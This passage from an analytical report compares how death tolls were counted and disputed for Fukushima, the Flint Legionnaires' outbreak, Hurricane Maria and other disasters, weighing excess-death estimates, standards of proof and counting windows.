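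His death was certified, but it is doubtful that radiation was the probable cause. At the rate the INWORKS study found among nuclear workers, the dose from his whole career would have raised his risk of dying of cancer by about 10%, which puts the chance that radiation caused his cancer at about one in 11. The dose he received after the accident accounts for less than half of that chance. The ministry's guideline gives workers the benefit of the doubt, which is reasonable in a compensation scheme but makes the decision weak evidence about what killed him.

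The best-known projection came from John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson at Stanford University in 2012. They used a computer model of the atmosphere to estimate how much radioactive material people around the world would be exposed to, then applied the linear no-threshold model. They projected about 130 cancer deaths, mostly in Japan, with a range of 15 to 1,100. They also estimated that the evacuation had prevented at most 245 radiation deaths, fewer than the nearly 600 deaths that newspapers were then attributing to the evacuation.

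Some critics of the estimate objected to any use of the linear no-threshold model at such low doses, as they had after Chernobyl. Jan Beyea, Edwin Lyman and Frank von Hippel accepted the model but argued that Ten Hoeve and Jacobson had largely neglected the radiation people would receive from contaminated ground over later decades. They thought the central estimate should be closer to 1,000 than to 130. This correction is important because at Chernobyl, too, most of the dose came after the first year.

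If Beyea and colleagues are right, radiation may eventually kill about 900 people, the lower estimate of deaths from the evacuation, though nobody will be able to tell which deaths radiation caused.

### The executives' trial

A criminal court had to consider whether people could be responsible for deaths in the evacuation. Public prosecutors had declined to charge anyone at Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), which ran the plant, but a citizens' panel overruled them. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, for professional negligence resulting in death and injury. The trial began in June 2017, and the lawyers asked for five-year sentences, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*.

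The charges covered 44 deaths and 13 injuries. The dead were elderly patients of a hospital and a nursing home whose health had deteriorated during or after the evacuation, and the injured included soldiers hurt in explosions at the plant. The prosecution left out more than 1,500 other deaths that panels had certified by then. It would have had to prove causation for each victim to a criminal standard, which is far easier for a bedridden patient who died on a bus than for someone who had a stroke in temporary housing two years later.

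The argument in court was mainly about the tsunami. In 2002 a government body published a long-term assessment of earthquake risk. In 2008 Tepco received a calculation, based on that assessment, that waves of more than 15 metres could reach the coast at Fukushima. The prosecution argued that the executives should have acted on this. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the High Court upheld the verdict in January 2023, as The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima disaster* reported.

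Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him. On March 5, 2025, the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal and made the other two acquittals final, according to The Japan Times (2025). The judges considered the 2002 assessment too unreliable for the executives to have foreseen a tsunami of that size, Newsday reported. That was enough to decide the case, so the acquittals do not rule out that the accident caused the 44 deaths.

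Shareholders won a civil case in 2022, when a court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling on June 6, 2025, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.

### Was the evacuation too large or too long?

If the meltdowns made the evacuation necessary, its victims seem to belong in the accident's toll, much as Chernobyl's toll includes the patients whose transplants contributed to their deaths. If the evacuation was a mistake, the officials who ordered it bear some of the responsibility. *Health Impact Caused by a Nuclear Disaster*, a commentary published by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, blames the deaths on "a misguided evacuation plan".

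Murakami and colleagues tested part of this argument by comparing how much life the residents and staff of three Minamisoma nursing homes would have lost under different policies. The residents lost about 11,000 days of life in total, or 58 days each, because of the hurried evacuation. If everyone had stayed and received 20 millisieverts in the first year, the level at which the government ordered people to leave, residents and staff together would have lost about 1,100 days. Even at 100 millisieverts, they would have lost 5,800 days.

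Waiting until June 20 for a properly prepared move would have added just 27 days of lost life from radiation. The 27-day figure is optimistic because it assumes that a careful evacuation would have killed nobody and that the homes could have kept operating for three months. But the difference is so large that both assumptions could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion.

In the nine towns that emptied completely, about one resident in 50 died in a way certified as disaster-related. At a risk of 5% per sievert, radiation would cause that many deaths only if the average resident received 400 millisieverts, 20 times the level for evacuation. But the two risks fall on different people. People over 65 accounted for 90% of the certified deaths in the prefecture, and many of them had few years left, while radiation is most dangerous to children. Evacuation could still have been right for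 young families, even though it led to deaths among older people.

Critics also object to how long the evacuation lasted. In 2017 Philip Thomas and colleagues weighed the cost of relocation against the years of life it saved, and found it hard to justify relocating anyone from around Fukushima for radiological reasons. The evacuation order for the southern part of Minamisoma stayed in force until July 2016, according to *Categorization of disaster-related deaths in Minamisoma city after the Fukushima nuclear disaster*. In May 2026 Fukushima Prefecture still counted 22,625 evacuees, although evacuation orders covered only about 2.2% of its area. Yasumura reports that 6.1% of survey respondents from the evacuated areas had signs of serious mental distress in 2021, twice the national rate, and that distress was more common among those still living outside the prefecture.

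The main reply is that nobody knew in March 2011 how bad the accident would become. Explosions damaged three reactor buildings between March 12 and March 15, after the first order to leave. The releases could have been much larger, or the wind could have blown inland for longer. Shogo Takahara of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose calculations appear in Matsumoto and colleagues' report, modelled a release like the one from the plant's second reactor. He estimated that people within 30 km might receive more than 100 millisieverts in a week, the international criterion for protective action, and that staying indoors for the first two days would reduce the dose to about 40% of the outdoor dose. The low doses after the evacuation were also partly a result of it, so they don't prove that it was unnecessary.

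This is a good defence of the initial evacuation order, but a weaker defence of keeping people away for years after officials had measured the contamination. By then, officials could have weighed the remaining radiation dose against the harm of staying away. In Fukushima, 939 of the certified deaths came after the first year.

Another reply is that many institutions could not have stayed open whatever the government decided. The Minamisoma nursing homes were under no order to leave. Matsumoto and colleagues write that "an excessive response" led to many deaths, but they also describe hospitals in the stay-indoors zone that had to evacuate because they ran out of staff and supplies. A smaller compulsory evacuation zone might not have saved their patients unless someone had also persuaded drivers to deliver food and nurses with young children to keep coming to work. Japan's criteria for choosing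 between evacuation and shelter still depend on radiation levels in the air, with no detailed standard for a hospital that is safe from radiation but doesn't have the staff to stay open.

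## Flint and Puerto Rico: official counts against excess deaths

Japan's panels certified more than 2,000 indirect deaths because they took applications from families and often gave them the benefit of the doubt. Officials in Michigan and Puerto Rico counted more strictly. After the city of Flint changed its water supply in 2014, the state recorded 12 deaths from Legionnaires' disease, all in patients with a positive laboratory test. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, Puerto Rico's government recorded 64 deaths. Epidemiologists estimated about 70 excess deaths in Flint's county and about 3,000 in Puerto Rico.

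### The outbreak in Flint

In April 2014 Flint stopped buying treated Lake Huron water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River. The river water was much more corrosive, and the city did not add the corrosion control that federal rules required, according to *Interactive Effects of Copper Pipe, Stagnation, Corrosion Control, and Disinfectant Residual*. Lead from the pipes got into the water, causing a national scandal. Chlorine levels also fell, which helps *Legionella* bacteria grow. People who breathe in droplets of contaminated water can develop Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that kills about one patient in ten.

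Genesee County, which includes Flint, had between six and 13 cases of Legionnaires' disease a year from 2009 to 2013, and no deaths. From June 2014 to October 2015 it had 90 cases. According to the State of Michigan's *Epidemiology of Legionnaires' Disease in Genesee County, Michigan, 2014-2017* (2018), the health department's death count included confirmed patients who died during treatment or within 30 days of leaving hospital, and any whose death certificate listed the disease. Four deaths in 2014 and eight in 2015 met this definition. Two of the 12 people who died lived outside the county.

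The 30-day limit is standard practice, but it affects the toll here. Childress, in *We Found Dozens of Uncounted Deaths During the Flint Water Crisis*, reported for the documentary program Frontline that at least 20 more of the diagnosed patients died in the months and years after the limit. Including all of them would raise the toll to 32. That is probably too high, because Legionnaires' disease mostly affects people who are older or already ill, and some of the 20 would have died anyway.

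A larger gap comes from untested patients. Legionnaires' disease looks like other pneumonias, and broad-spectrum antibiotics often cure it, so a doctor can cure a patient without learning which bacterium caused the illness. If an untested patient dies, the death certificate will probably give pneumonia as the cause. Even the usual urine test detects only the most common type of the bacterium. Researchers in Connecticut estimated that doctors diagnose only 10.6% of the Legionnaires' cases they treat in hospital. *Legionnaires' Disease Cases at a Large Community Hospital* reports that 28% of the pneumonia cases studied at a Toronto hospital in the summer of 2018 were Legionnaires' disease, though most of those belonged to local outbreaks.

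Doctors usually test more when they know of an outbreak, but few in Genesee County knew. Officials notified infection-control staff at local hospitals in February 2015, eight months after the first cases, and told the public in January 2016, when the outbreak was over. The county's hospitals did 45% more urine tests that year than in 2015. By comparison, New York's health department alerted doctors within a week during a 2015 outbreak in the South Bronx.

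### Seventy excess pneumonia deaths

Frontline's reporters went through death certificates and found that 115 people in the city of Flint had died of pneumonia during the outbreak. That number is a total, so Frontline commissioned three epidemiologists at Emory University to estimate the excess. (Binney and colleagues disclosed that the program paid two of them and had no influence on the results.)

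Binney, Nelson and Chamberlain (2019), in *Excess Pneumonia Mortality During a Legionnaires’ Disease Outbreak in Flint, Michigan*, compared Genesee County with 45 similar counties in Michigan and four nearby states from 2011 to 2017. They counted every death certificate that mentioned Legionnaires' disease or a non-viral pneumonia. Genesee's death rate from these causes was 6% lower than that of the other counties outside the outbreak, but 31% higher from May to October 2014 and 13% higher over the following year.

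The epidemiologists then used the months unaffected by the outbreak to predict how many people in Genesee would have died without it. They estimated 70 excess deaths, with a 90% uncertainty interval of 36 to 103. The data included deaths that doctors had attributed to Legionnaires' disease, so the 70 should already include most of the official deaths, and the two figures cannot simply be added. The journal *Epidemiology* published the study in 2020 as *Excess Pneumonia Mortality During a 2014-2015 Legionnaires' Disease Outbreak in Genesee County*, with the same estimate.

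A much cruder calculation gives nearly the same number. Bridge Michigan reported the state's figures for pneumonia deaths in the county as 53 in 2013, 90 in 2014 and 87 in 2015. With 2013 as the baseline, the excess is:

(90 − 53) + (87 − 53) = 71

The close agreement is partly luck. The state's figures cover two full calendar years, and 2013 may have been unusually mild. The figures are also far lower than the Emory study's average of about 209 pneumonia deaths a year, presumably because the state left out death certificates that mentioned pneumonia only as a contributing cause.

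The health department had also noticed the rise and attributed it to influenza. But influenza does not easily explain a rise that was steepest in the summer of 2014, when pneumonia deaths fell as usual in the comparison counties. The Emory team had also excluded viral pneumonia.

If someone had to decide whether the outbreak killed more than 50 people, the official count would give a clear no and the best statistical estimate a yes, but 50 lies well inside the interval. The interval can be turned into a rough probability. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the excess was above 50 is about 84%. Binney and colleagues also tried other versions of their model, which change the answer somewhat:

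| Version of the model | Excess deaths | 90% interval | Chance of more than 50 | Chance of more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak starts in June 2014 | 64.7 | 32 to 96 | 78% | 3% |
| Outbreak starts in May 2014 (main estimate) | 70.0 | 36 to 103 | 84% | 7% |
| Allows for unusually high deaths in 2017 | 80.4 | 47 to 112 | 94% | 16% |

All three intervals include 50, and two include 100. These are 90% intervals, and the more common 95% interval would be wider, at about 30 to 110 for the main estimate. Whether the toll counts as having passed 50 therefore depends on the standard of proof. All three versions of the estimate would meet a standard of "more likely than not", but none would meet a standard of 95% confidence.

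These probabilities concern excess pneumonia deaths, and Binney and colleagues thought it unlikely that Legionnaires' disease caused all 70. Emily Ricotta, an epidemiologist who reviewed the work for Frontline, believed there were some excess deaths but hesitated to attribute them broadly. She asked why the rise was so much smaller in 2015, when the state recorded more Legionnaires' cases and twice as many deaths as in 2014. The Emory team had no explanation. The February 2015 notice to hospitals may have led doctors to diagnose and treat more cases, but it was a single email to infection-control staff and may not have changed much.

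One reason to believe the estimate is that pneumonia deaths rose most in western Flint and the county's northwest, which also had the highest rates of diagnosed Legionnaires' disease. Several dozen missed deaths is also plausible given how often doctors miss the disease. If they diagnosed only 10.6% of cases, as in Connecticut, the 90 known cases would imply about 850 in all, and a death rate of 10% would mean about 85 deaths. Genesee's doctors may have diagnosed a larger share, which would make the total smaller.

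### The river or the hospital

Whether the change of water supply caused these deaths depends on where the bacteria came from, which the state and several groups of scientists disagreed about. The health department blamed McLaren Flint, a local hospital. Of the 90 patients, 51 had been there as patients or visitors in the two weeks before they fell ill, including at least ten of the 12 who died. Only one of the 12 lived in a home with Flint water.

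In September 2014 McLaren found *Legionella* in 75% of the patient rooms it tested. Two weeks of daily tests that December found none in the water entering the hospital, and the hospital's consultant concluded that the bacteria persisted because of conditions inside the building. In August 2015 the hospital treated its pipes with heat and large doses of chlorine. Cases linked to the hospital then fell sharply, about two months before Flint returned to Detroit water.

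This is good evidence that many people caught the disease at McLaren, but it does not rule out the river water as a cause, because the river also supplied the hospital. *Legionella* grows best in warm water, so tests in December cannot show what was entering the building in summer. Michigan Public's *Case against Michigan health director may be at pivotal point* (2017) reports that the engineer Shawn McElmurry testified that bacteria in the city's pipes may have undermined the hospital's attempts to clean its own pipes.

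McElmurry was part of a team led by the economist Sammy Zahran, which found that Flint residents were seven times more likely to develop the disease while the city used river water. The risk rose as chlorine in their water fell, and the hospital outbreak alone could not explain the increase, according to Colorado State University's *CSU researchers lead study on cause of disease outbreak in Flint, Michigan*. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the team attributed about 80% of the cases to the switch in water supply. If the same share applied to the excess pneumonia deaths, the switch would account for 56 of the 70, just over 50.

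Genetic tests might have identified the source of the infections, but the state had few bacterial samples from patients. Garner, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Whole-Genome Sequences of Legionella pneumophila in Tap Water*, compared samples from ten patients with 103 samples from water and found a wide range of strains in both. They had collected the water a year after the patients fell ill, when the city had stopped using the river. Another 23 patients had neither Flint water at home nor any known contact with McLaren, so some cases may have had a third source.

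The dispute also reached a criminal court. Prosecutors charged Nick Lyon, the director of the state health department, with involuntary manslaughter over the deaths of Robert Skidmore and John Snyder, who had both contracted Legionnaires' disease. Lyon had known of the outbreak about a year before the public did, and the prosecution argued that a warning would have saved the two men. For that argument to hold, the disease had to have killed them, whether the bacteria came from the river or the hospital. The defence questioned this, pointing out that neither man's death certificate listed the disease, according to Michigan Public (2018).

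On August 20, 2018, after 11 months of hearings, Judge David Goggins found enough evidence to send Lyon to trial. Goggins said a public warning would probably have prevented both deaths, according to *Top State Health Official to Stand Trial for Flint Water Crisis Role* (Ruble, 2018). His ruling required only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A new prosecution team dropped all the charges in 2019, according to FRONTLINE's *Amid Water Crisis, Michigan's Top Health Official Said Flint Residents Have to*, so no jury considered what had killed the two men.

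### Puerto Rico's 64 deaths

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, two weeks after Hurricane Irma had damaged the island. Between then and the end of the year, the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without a mobile phone signal. In the most remote areas, 83% of households had no electricity for the whole period. People who relied on dialysis, breathing equipment or regular medicines remained in danger long after the storm had passed.

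By early December the official toll was 64. The Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm every disaster death, so somebody had to bring the body to San Juan, the capital, or a medical examiner had to travel to it over damaged roads. This procedure works reasonably well for deaths caused by a falling wall, but it is much less likely to count someone who dies of kidney failure at home because her clinic has no power.

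Her doctor could still have recorded the hurricane on the death certificate as a contributing condition. Federal guidelines recommend this, and they count deaths from the loss of medical services as disaster deaths. But George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, a study that the island's governor commissioned, found that most doctors had no formal training in filling out death certificates. Some found the guidelines confusing, while others thought that linking a death to the hurricane was too subjective or worried about being sued.

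The certificates were otherwise good. Doctors nearly always recorded the age and sex of the dead, and fewer than 1% of certificates gave a medically inconsistent cause. But a certificate that listed only kidney failure could be medically correct and still omit why the patient died that week. Puerto Rico's health department has since required all licensed doctors to learn how to certify hurricane-related deaths, according to *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*.

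### A survey of 3,299 households

Other researchers and journalists soon estimated more than 1,000 excess deaths in September and October. In December the government stopped sharing its mortality data, so Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, used a household survey instead. In January and February 2018 their interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had lived there in 2017 and who had died. Of the 9,522 people in those households, 38 had died between the hurricane and the end of 2017.

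That is equivalent to 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people a year, compared with an official rate of about 8.8 for the same months of 2016. Applied to about 3.03 million people over 102 days, the difference gives:

(0.01431 − 0.00882) × 3,030,000 × 102/365 ≈ 4,650 deaths

The published estimate is 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 793 to 8,498. The interval is wide because the estimate depends on very few deaths. The survey found only about 15 more deaths than the roughly 23 expected at the 2016 rate, and each of those 15 represents about 319 deaths on the whole island. If seven fewer people in the sample had died, the estimate would have been about 2,400. Kishore and colleagues chose the survey's size to detect a 50% rise in mortality, which requires far fewer households than measuring the rise precisely.

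News reports often gave 4,645 as the death toll. Kishore (2018) responded in *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ* that nobody knew exactly how many people had died, and that 4,645 was simply the middle of the range. Even the survey's lower limit was 12 times the official figure, so the survey was still precise enough to rule that figure out. The interval for Maria is more than 100 times as wide as the one for Flint, but it lies entirely above 100 deaths, so the survey shows much more clearly than the Flint study whether the toll passed a threshold of 50 or 100.

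The survey missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left in their homes to answer it. Kishore and colleagues adjusted for this by assuming that people living alone had died at their 2016 rate, which raised the estimate to 5,740 (95% confidence interval 1,506 to 9,889).

Emigration also made the death rate harder to estimate. Respondents reported household members who had moved away, and Kishore and colleagues treated anyone missing as alive. If a whole family had left, interviewers went to a neighbouring house instead. People who left their homes and did not return had a median age of 25, compared with 50 for everyone else, so emigration alone could raise the death rate by leaving an older population behind. But the researchers found higher death rates across age groups, which the departure of young people would not explain.

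It is less clear which population the researchers used for the whole island. The paper describes multiplying by the official 2016 population of about 3.4 million, but the published estimate and interval match 3.03 million, the survey's own estimate of the population after the hurricane. Multiplying by 3.4 million would have given a central estimate of about 5,200.

### How 2,975 became the official toll

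The government released its death records three days after the survey appeared, but it did not change the toll. It was waiting for the George Washington University study to settle the debate, according to Carrier Management (2018). On August 28, 2018, the governor raised the official figure from 64 to 2,975 (Coto, 2018, *Hurricane's death toll in Puerto Rico put at nearly 3,000*).

The university's researchers had records of all registered deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, so they did not have to extrapolate from a sample. They used deaths since July 2010 to predict how many to expect, allowing for age, sex, season and the wealth of each municipality. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,658 to 3,290. In the journal version, *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018)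 point out that the method does not depend on what doctors wrote as the cause of death.

The estimate of excess deaths depends on how many people were still living on the island. The researchers estimated that the population fell by about 8% in five months, from 3.33 million to 3.05 million. If the people who left had faced an average risk of death, their departure would have reduced the expected number of deaths by about 200 a month by February, and an analyst who ignored it would have understated the excess by that amount. The researchers therefore ran a "census" scenario without the extra emigration and a "displacement" scenario with it, and used the second for their main result.

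Their method left emigrants out of both the expected and the observed deaths. It would not have counted a man who flew to Florida for dialysis and died there, but relatives who had stayed behind could have reported his death in the household survey.

| Source | Method | Period | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, December 2017 | Confirmed deaths | From September 20 | 64 | None |
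| Kishore and colleagues | Excess deaths from a survey | To December 31 | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 |
| Kishore and colleagues, adjusted | The same, allowing for people living alone | To December 31 | 5,740 | 1,506 to 9,889 |
| George Washington University | Excess deaths from registrations | September to February | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 |

The two studies are consistent, because the university's interval lies entirely within the survey's. The university's estimate is more reliable, since it is based on thousands of deaths rather than 38. A review cited by *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* compared all the estimates and, after accounting for displacement, put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 deaths.

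President Donald Trump rejected the new toll in September 2018, writing on Twitter that people who had died for any reason, such as old age, had simply been added to the list. That misdescribes the method, which subtracts the expected number of deaths from the observed number. Ordinary deaths from old age are in both numbers, so they cancel out.

A stronger objection is that the interval of 2,658 to 3,290 applies only if the displacement scenario is right, and does not cover the difference between the two scenarios. The new toll is also a statistical total with no list of names, so it cannot officially link a particular person's death to the hurricane, which relatives may need to qualify for disaster aid. The count may also have ended too early, in February 2018, when the risk of death was still elevated in the poorest municipalities and among men aged 65 and over.

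### Counting for 15 years after a storm

How long such an effect might last is the subject of Young and Hsiang (2024), in *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*. Earlier work, such as Parks, Kontis and colleagues (2023), in *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States*, had looked at short periods after storms. Young and Hsiang examined monthly death rates for up to 20 years after each of the 501 hurricanes and tropical storms that reached the contiguous United States between 1930 and 2015. (Puerto Rico was not included.)

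A storm hits a particular state in a particular month largely by chance. Young and Hsiang could therefore compare a state's death rate after a storm with its rate at other times, adjusting for season, temperature, long-term trends in the state and nationwide events such as influenza epidemics. The effects of different storms overlap, so they used a statistical technique called deconvolution to estimate each storm's effect.

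Young and Hsiang found that death rates stayed above normal for 172 months after a storm, or more than 14 years. The average storm led to between 7,170 and 11,430 excess deaths, compared with 24 in government statistics. They write that they at first suspected an error in their calculations.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the length of the counting window. The effect they measured is small in the month of the storm, grows for almost six years and then fades. Their published curve makes it possible to estimate the toll of an average storm for shorter windows:

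| Counting window | Share of the excess deaths | Approximate deaths per storm |
|---|---|---|
| Month of the storm | 0.6% | 44 to 70 |
| First year | 6% | 420 to 670 |
| First five years | 39% | 2,800 to 4,400 |
| 172 months | 100% | 7,170 to 11,430 |

In the first month the estimate is only two or three times the official figure, and most of the deaths come after the fifth year.

When Young and Hsiang repeated the analysis with the storms shuffled among months and states, the effect disappeared, so the method does not seem to produce it on its own. Because storms arrive at random times, an unrelated trend is also unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

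The range of 7,170 to 11,430 greatly understates the uncertainty about the size of the effect, because it covers only differences between versions of the model and leaves out statistical error within each version. The main estimate for one state is an average of 37 excess deaths per 100,000 people, with a standard error of about 12, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 61.

Young and Hsiang also did not show how a storm kills someone ten years later. They suggest that families spend their retirement savings on repairs and have less left for healthcare, that younger relatives move away, or that governments cut health budgets to pay for rebuilding. These explanations are possible, but the study did not test them. Most of the excess deaths, 59%, fall into a miscellaneous category that includes diabetes, suicide and sudden infant death.

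Migration could also distort the results. The study measures state death rates, which rise if healthier or richer people move away after a storm, even if nobody dies earlier. Young and Hsiang argue that too few people move for this to explain their results. They also found higher mortality within separate age groups, so a loss of young people cannot fully explain the increase, but they had no data on the health or income of those who left.

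Some of the study's implications are hard to accept without more evidence. It attributes 13% of all deaths in Florida and a quarter of infant deaths in the contiguous United States to earlier storms. Almost all of these infants died more than 21 months after the storm, so they were conceived after it. The storm could still have contributed by making their families poorer, but so could many other events in the years between.

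The study is evidence that storms do lasting harm, but an average over 501 storms cannot show how many people a particular hurricane killed. If Maria's effects lasted 172 months, they would continue until January 2032, and a full count would have to separate deaths caused by the hurricane from those caused by the Covid-19 pandemic.

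## What made the counts differ

Young and Hsiang estimated thousands of deaths per storm, compared with an official average of 24, mainly because they counted deaths for 14 years after each storm. The length of the counting period also mattered in London, Flint and Fukushima. But across the seven disasters from the London smog to Hurricane Maria, it explains less of the disagreement than which kinds of death could be counted and how much proof was required.

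The table compares the lowest and highest serious figures. A figure counts as serious if an official body adopted it, or if it comes from a published calculation that others can check and that rests mostly on data. Yablokov's figure of 985,000 deaths from Chernobyl doesn't qualify, because about three-quarters of those deaths come from rates he assumed. Amnesty International's total for Bhopal barely qualifies. Where a source gave a range but no best estimate, the table uses the lower end.

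| Disaster | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Ratio | Years until the higher figure | More than 50? (lowest / highest) | More than 100? (lowest / highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smog | 4,000 (General Register Office) | 12,000 (Bell and Davis) | 3 | 49 | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |
| Windscale | 20 (NRPB) | About 100 (Clarke, the NRPB's director) | 5 | 33 | No / yes | No / on the line |
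| Bhopal | 3,000 (Supreme Court of India) | 22,000 (Amnesty International) | 7 | 20 | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |
| Chernobyl | 45 (UNSCEAR) | 30,000 (Fairlie and Sumner) | 670 | 20 | No / yes | No / yes |
| Fukushima | 0 (UNSCEAR, residents only) | 2,350 (local panels) | None | 15 | No / yes | No / yes |
| Flint | 12 (State of Michigan) | 70 (Binney and colleagues) | 6 | 5 | No / yes | No / no |
| Puerto Rico | 64 (Puerto Rico's government) | 4,645 (Kishore and colleagues) | 73 | Less than 1 | Yes / yes | No / yes |

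Fukushima has no ratio because its lowest figure is zero. For London and Bhopal, both figures are far above 50 and 100. For each of the other five, whether the toll passes at least one of those numbers depends on the source.

### The choices behind the gaps

Whether to count projected deaths changes a toll more than any other choice. Chernobyl's toll is 45 if only identified people are counted. Multiplying the combined doses of the 600,000 most exposed people by the usual risk of 5% per sievert gives 1,980 projected deaths, 44 times as many. At Windscale, the toll among the public is zero without projected deaths.

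Anyone who accepts projected deaths then has to decide how far from the accident to stop. This also mattered most at Chernobyl, where going from those 600,000 people to everyone the fallout reached raises the projection about fifteenfold. Together the two choices account for the whole ratio in the table:

(1,980 ÷ 45) × (30,000 ÷ 1,980) ≈ 670

Scientists have argued at least as much about the risk per sievert, but the main competing values, 5% and 10%, differ only by a factor of two.

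The standard of proof for an individual death had its largest effect in Puerto Rico. George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths, 46 times the 64 deaths the government had confirmed individually. The university's count covered two more months, but that explains little of the gap, because Kishore and colleagues' central estimate was even higher and covered deaths only to the end of December. In Flint, estimating excess deaths instead of confirming each one raised the toll about sixfold. In Bhopal, the state's figure based on registered claims is almost three times the number of certified deaths.

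Counting deaths caused by the response changes the toll very little in most of these cases. At Chernobyl, the response killed at most three people, all transplant patients. But at Fukushima, it caused somewhere between 900 and 2,200 deaths, nearly the whole toll of the nuclear accident, compared with one certified death from radiation.

The counting window mattered most in London, where counting for ten more weeks tripled the toll. A strict six-month limit would have cut Fukushima's certified deaths by more than half. Young and Hsiang attribute about 160 times as many deaths to an average storm over 172 months as over its first month. If they are right, the window belongs near the top of the ranking, but the estimate comes from a single statistical study.

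### What better data could settle

Suppose there were a perfect register of everyone a disaster might have affected, with the date each person died and the date they would have died without the disaster. It would settle the arguments over influenza in London and untested pneumonia patients in Flint, how many people died in Bhopal's first three days, and whether half a millisievert of radiation from Chernobyl killed anyone in Sweden.

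At Fukushima, the register would settle much less. It could confirm that the evacuation shortened a nursing-home resident's life by two years, but people could still disagree about whether her death belongs in the toll of the nuclear accident or only in the record of a badly run evacuation. For London, the register might list hundreds of people who died three days early, and somebody would have to decide how early a death must be to count. At Chernobyl, people would still disagree about whether a toll published today should include someone who will die in 2050. More data cannot resolve these disagreements, because they are about what the word "toll" should mean.

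Large differences between death counts do not always last. Puerto Rico's figures differed by a factor of 73, but the dispute was mainly about facts, and the government adopted a new toll within three months of releasing its death records. London's figures differ by a factor of only three, yet that dispute is still unresolved after 25 years. Researchers could still narrow it by comparing London with other large towns in early 1953, but it is too late to carry out the household census that Bhopal needed in December 1984.

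How much harm low-dose radiation does is a factual question, but there may be no practical study that can answer it. Wing, Richardson and Hoffmann (2010) argue in *Cancer Risks near Nuclear Facilities* that the way researchers set up their studies can make this worse. If researchers assume from the start that the doses near a nuclear plant were too low to cause cancer, they will attribute any excess cancers to something else. The paper quotes the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose on a British inquiry into the Sellafield site, which includes Windscale. Rose described the committee's reasoning as "It couldn't have happened, so it didn't happen", and said the emissions figures it had received later proved wrong.

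That is a real weakness, but dose estimates are also evidence. Researchers who find an unexpected cluster of cancers can fairly ask how wrong the estimates would have to be to explain it. It is reasonable to suspect a small error, but if the doses would have to be hundreds of times higher than estimated, critics need independent evidence that they were.

### Tolls that fell or stayed near zero

This report covers these seven disasters because people dispute their death tolls, so they cannot show how often a first count is too low. The seven are also unusually large. In the paper on the London smog, Logan mentions two earlier fogs, which killed 64 people in Belgium's Meuse Valley in 1930 and 20 in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948. Slow disasters of that size are probably more common than ones that kill thousands, but fewer epidemiologists study them.

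Some well-known tolls have fallen instead. New York's list of the dead from the attack on the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, peaked at 6,700 names two weeks later, according to CBS News. An Associated Press story in the Sun Journal gives the peak number of missing-person reports as 6,886. Calls had come from all over the world, many with misspelled names or partial phone numbers. By early December the count was down to 3,300, as Lipton (2001) reported in *A New Count of the Dead, But Little Sense of Relief*. The city eventually reached 2,749, which a spokeswoman for the medical examiner said the office believed was final.

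In May 2007, the medical examiner, Charles Hirsch, added Felicia Dunn-Jones to the 9/11 death toll. She was a lawyer who had been caught in the dust cloud and died five months after the attack of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory lung disease. According to The New York Sun's *Woman Added to 9/11 Toll*, Hirsch had at first refused her family's request to add her because his office could not link her death to the dust "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". CBS News' *NYC Adds WTC Dust Death To 9/11 List* reports that he cited accumulated research showing that the dust could cause the disease or contribute to it. He may also have relaxed his standard of proof, since he now wrote that the dust had "contributed to" her death.

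By June 2011 the office had accepted only three such deaths, according to Shapiro and Liddy (2011). The third was Jerry Borg's, more than nine years after the attack. It brought the total to 2,753, which the City of New York's *Mayor Adams, Chief Medical Examiner Dr. Graham Announce Three New Identifications* (2025) still uses. That announcement also put the number of victims with identified remains at 1,653. For most of the others, families got death certificates from a court by providing documents or other proof that the person had been there.

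The September 11 toll looks settled partly because the medical examiner's list includes few people who died later. According to KFF Health News' *Firefighter Deaths From 9/11 Illnesses Nearly Equal Number Killed In Attack*, illnesses from the attack have killed almost as many firefighters as died that day. Counting these later firefighter deaths would add hundreds to the toll, and other rescue workers and residents have also died of such illnesses.

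For 17 years, the official toll of Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, was more than 1,800. In January 2023 the National Hurricane Center cut it by almost a quarter, to 1,392. Knabb, Rhome and Brown, in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina*, explain that the new figure relies mainly on medical logs for more than 1,000 victims. It consists of 520 direct deaths, 565 indirect deaths (318 of them from heart and circulatory causes) and 307 deaths with no identified cause.

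So the toll fell for some reason other than a refusal to count indirect deaths. But it is still a tally of individual deaths, and an estimate of excess deaths, like the one for Puerto Rico, might be higher. In August 2026, FOX Weather's *Remembering Hurricane Katrina, 21 years after one of America's worst natural disasters* reported that the exact number was still debated because of incomplete reporting and discrepancies in medical records. Federal officials raised Hurricane Maria's toll in the same round of updates that lowered Katrina's, according to FOX Weather's *Hurricane Katrina death toll drops, Hurricane Maria fatalities rise*.

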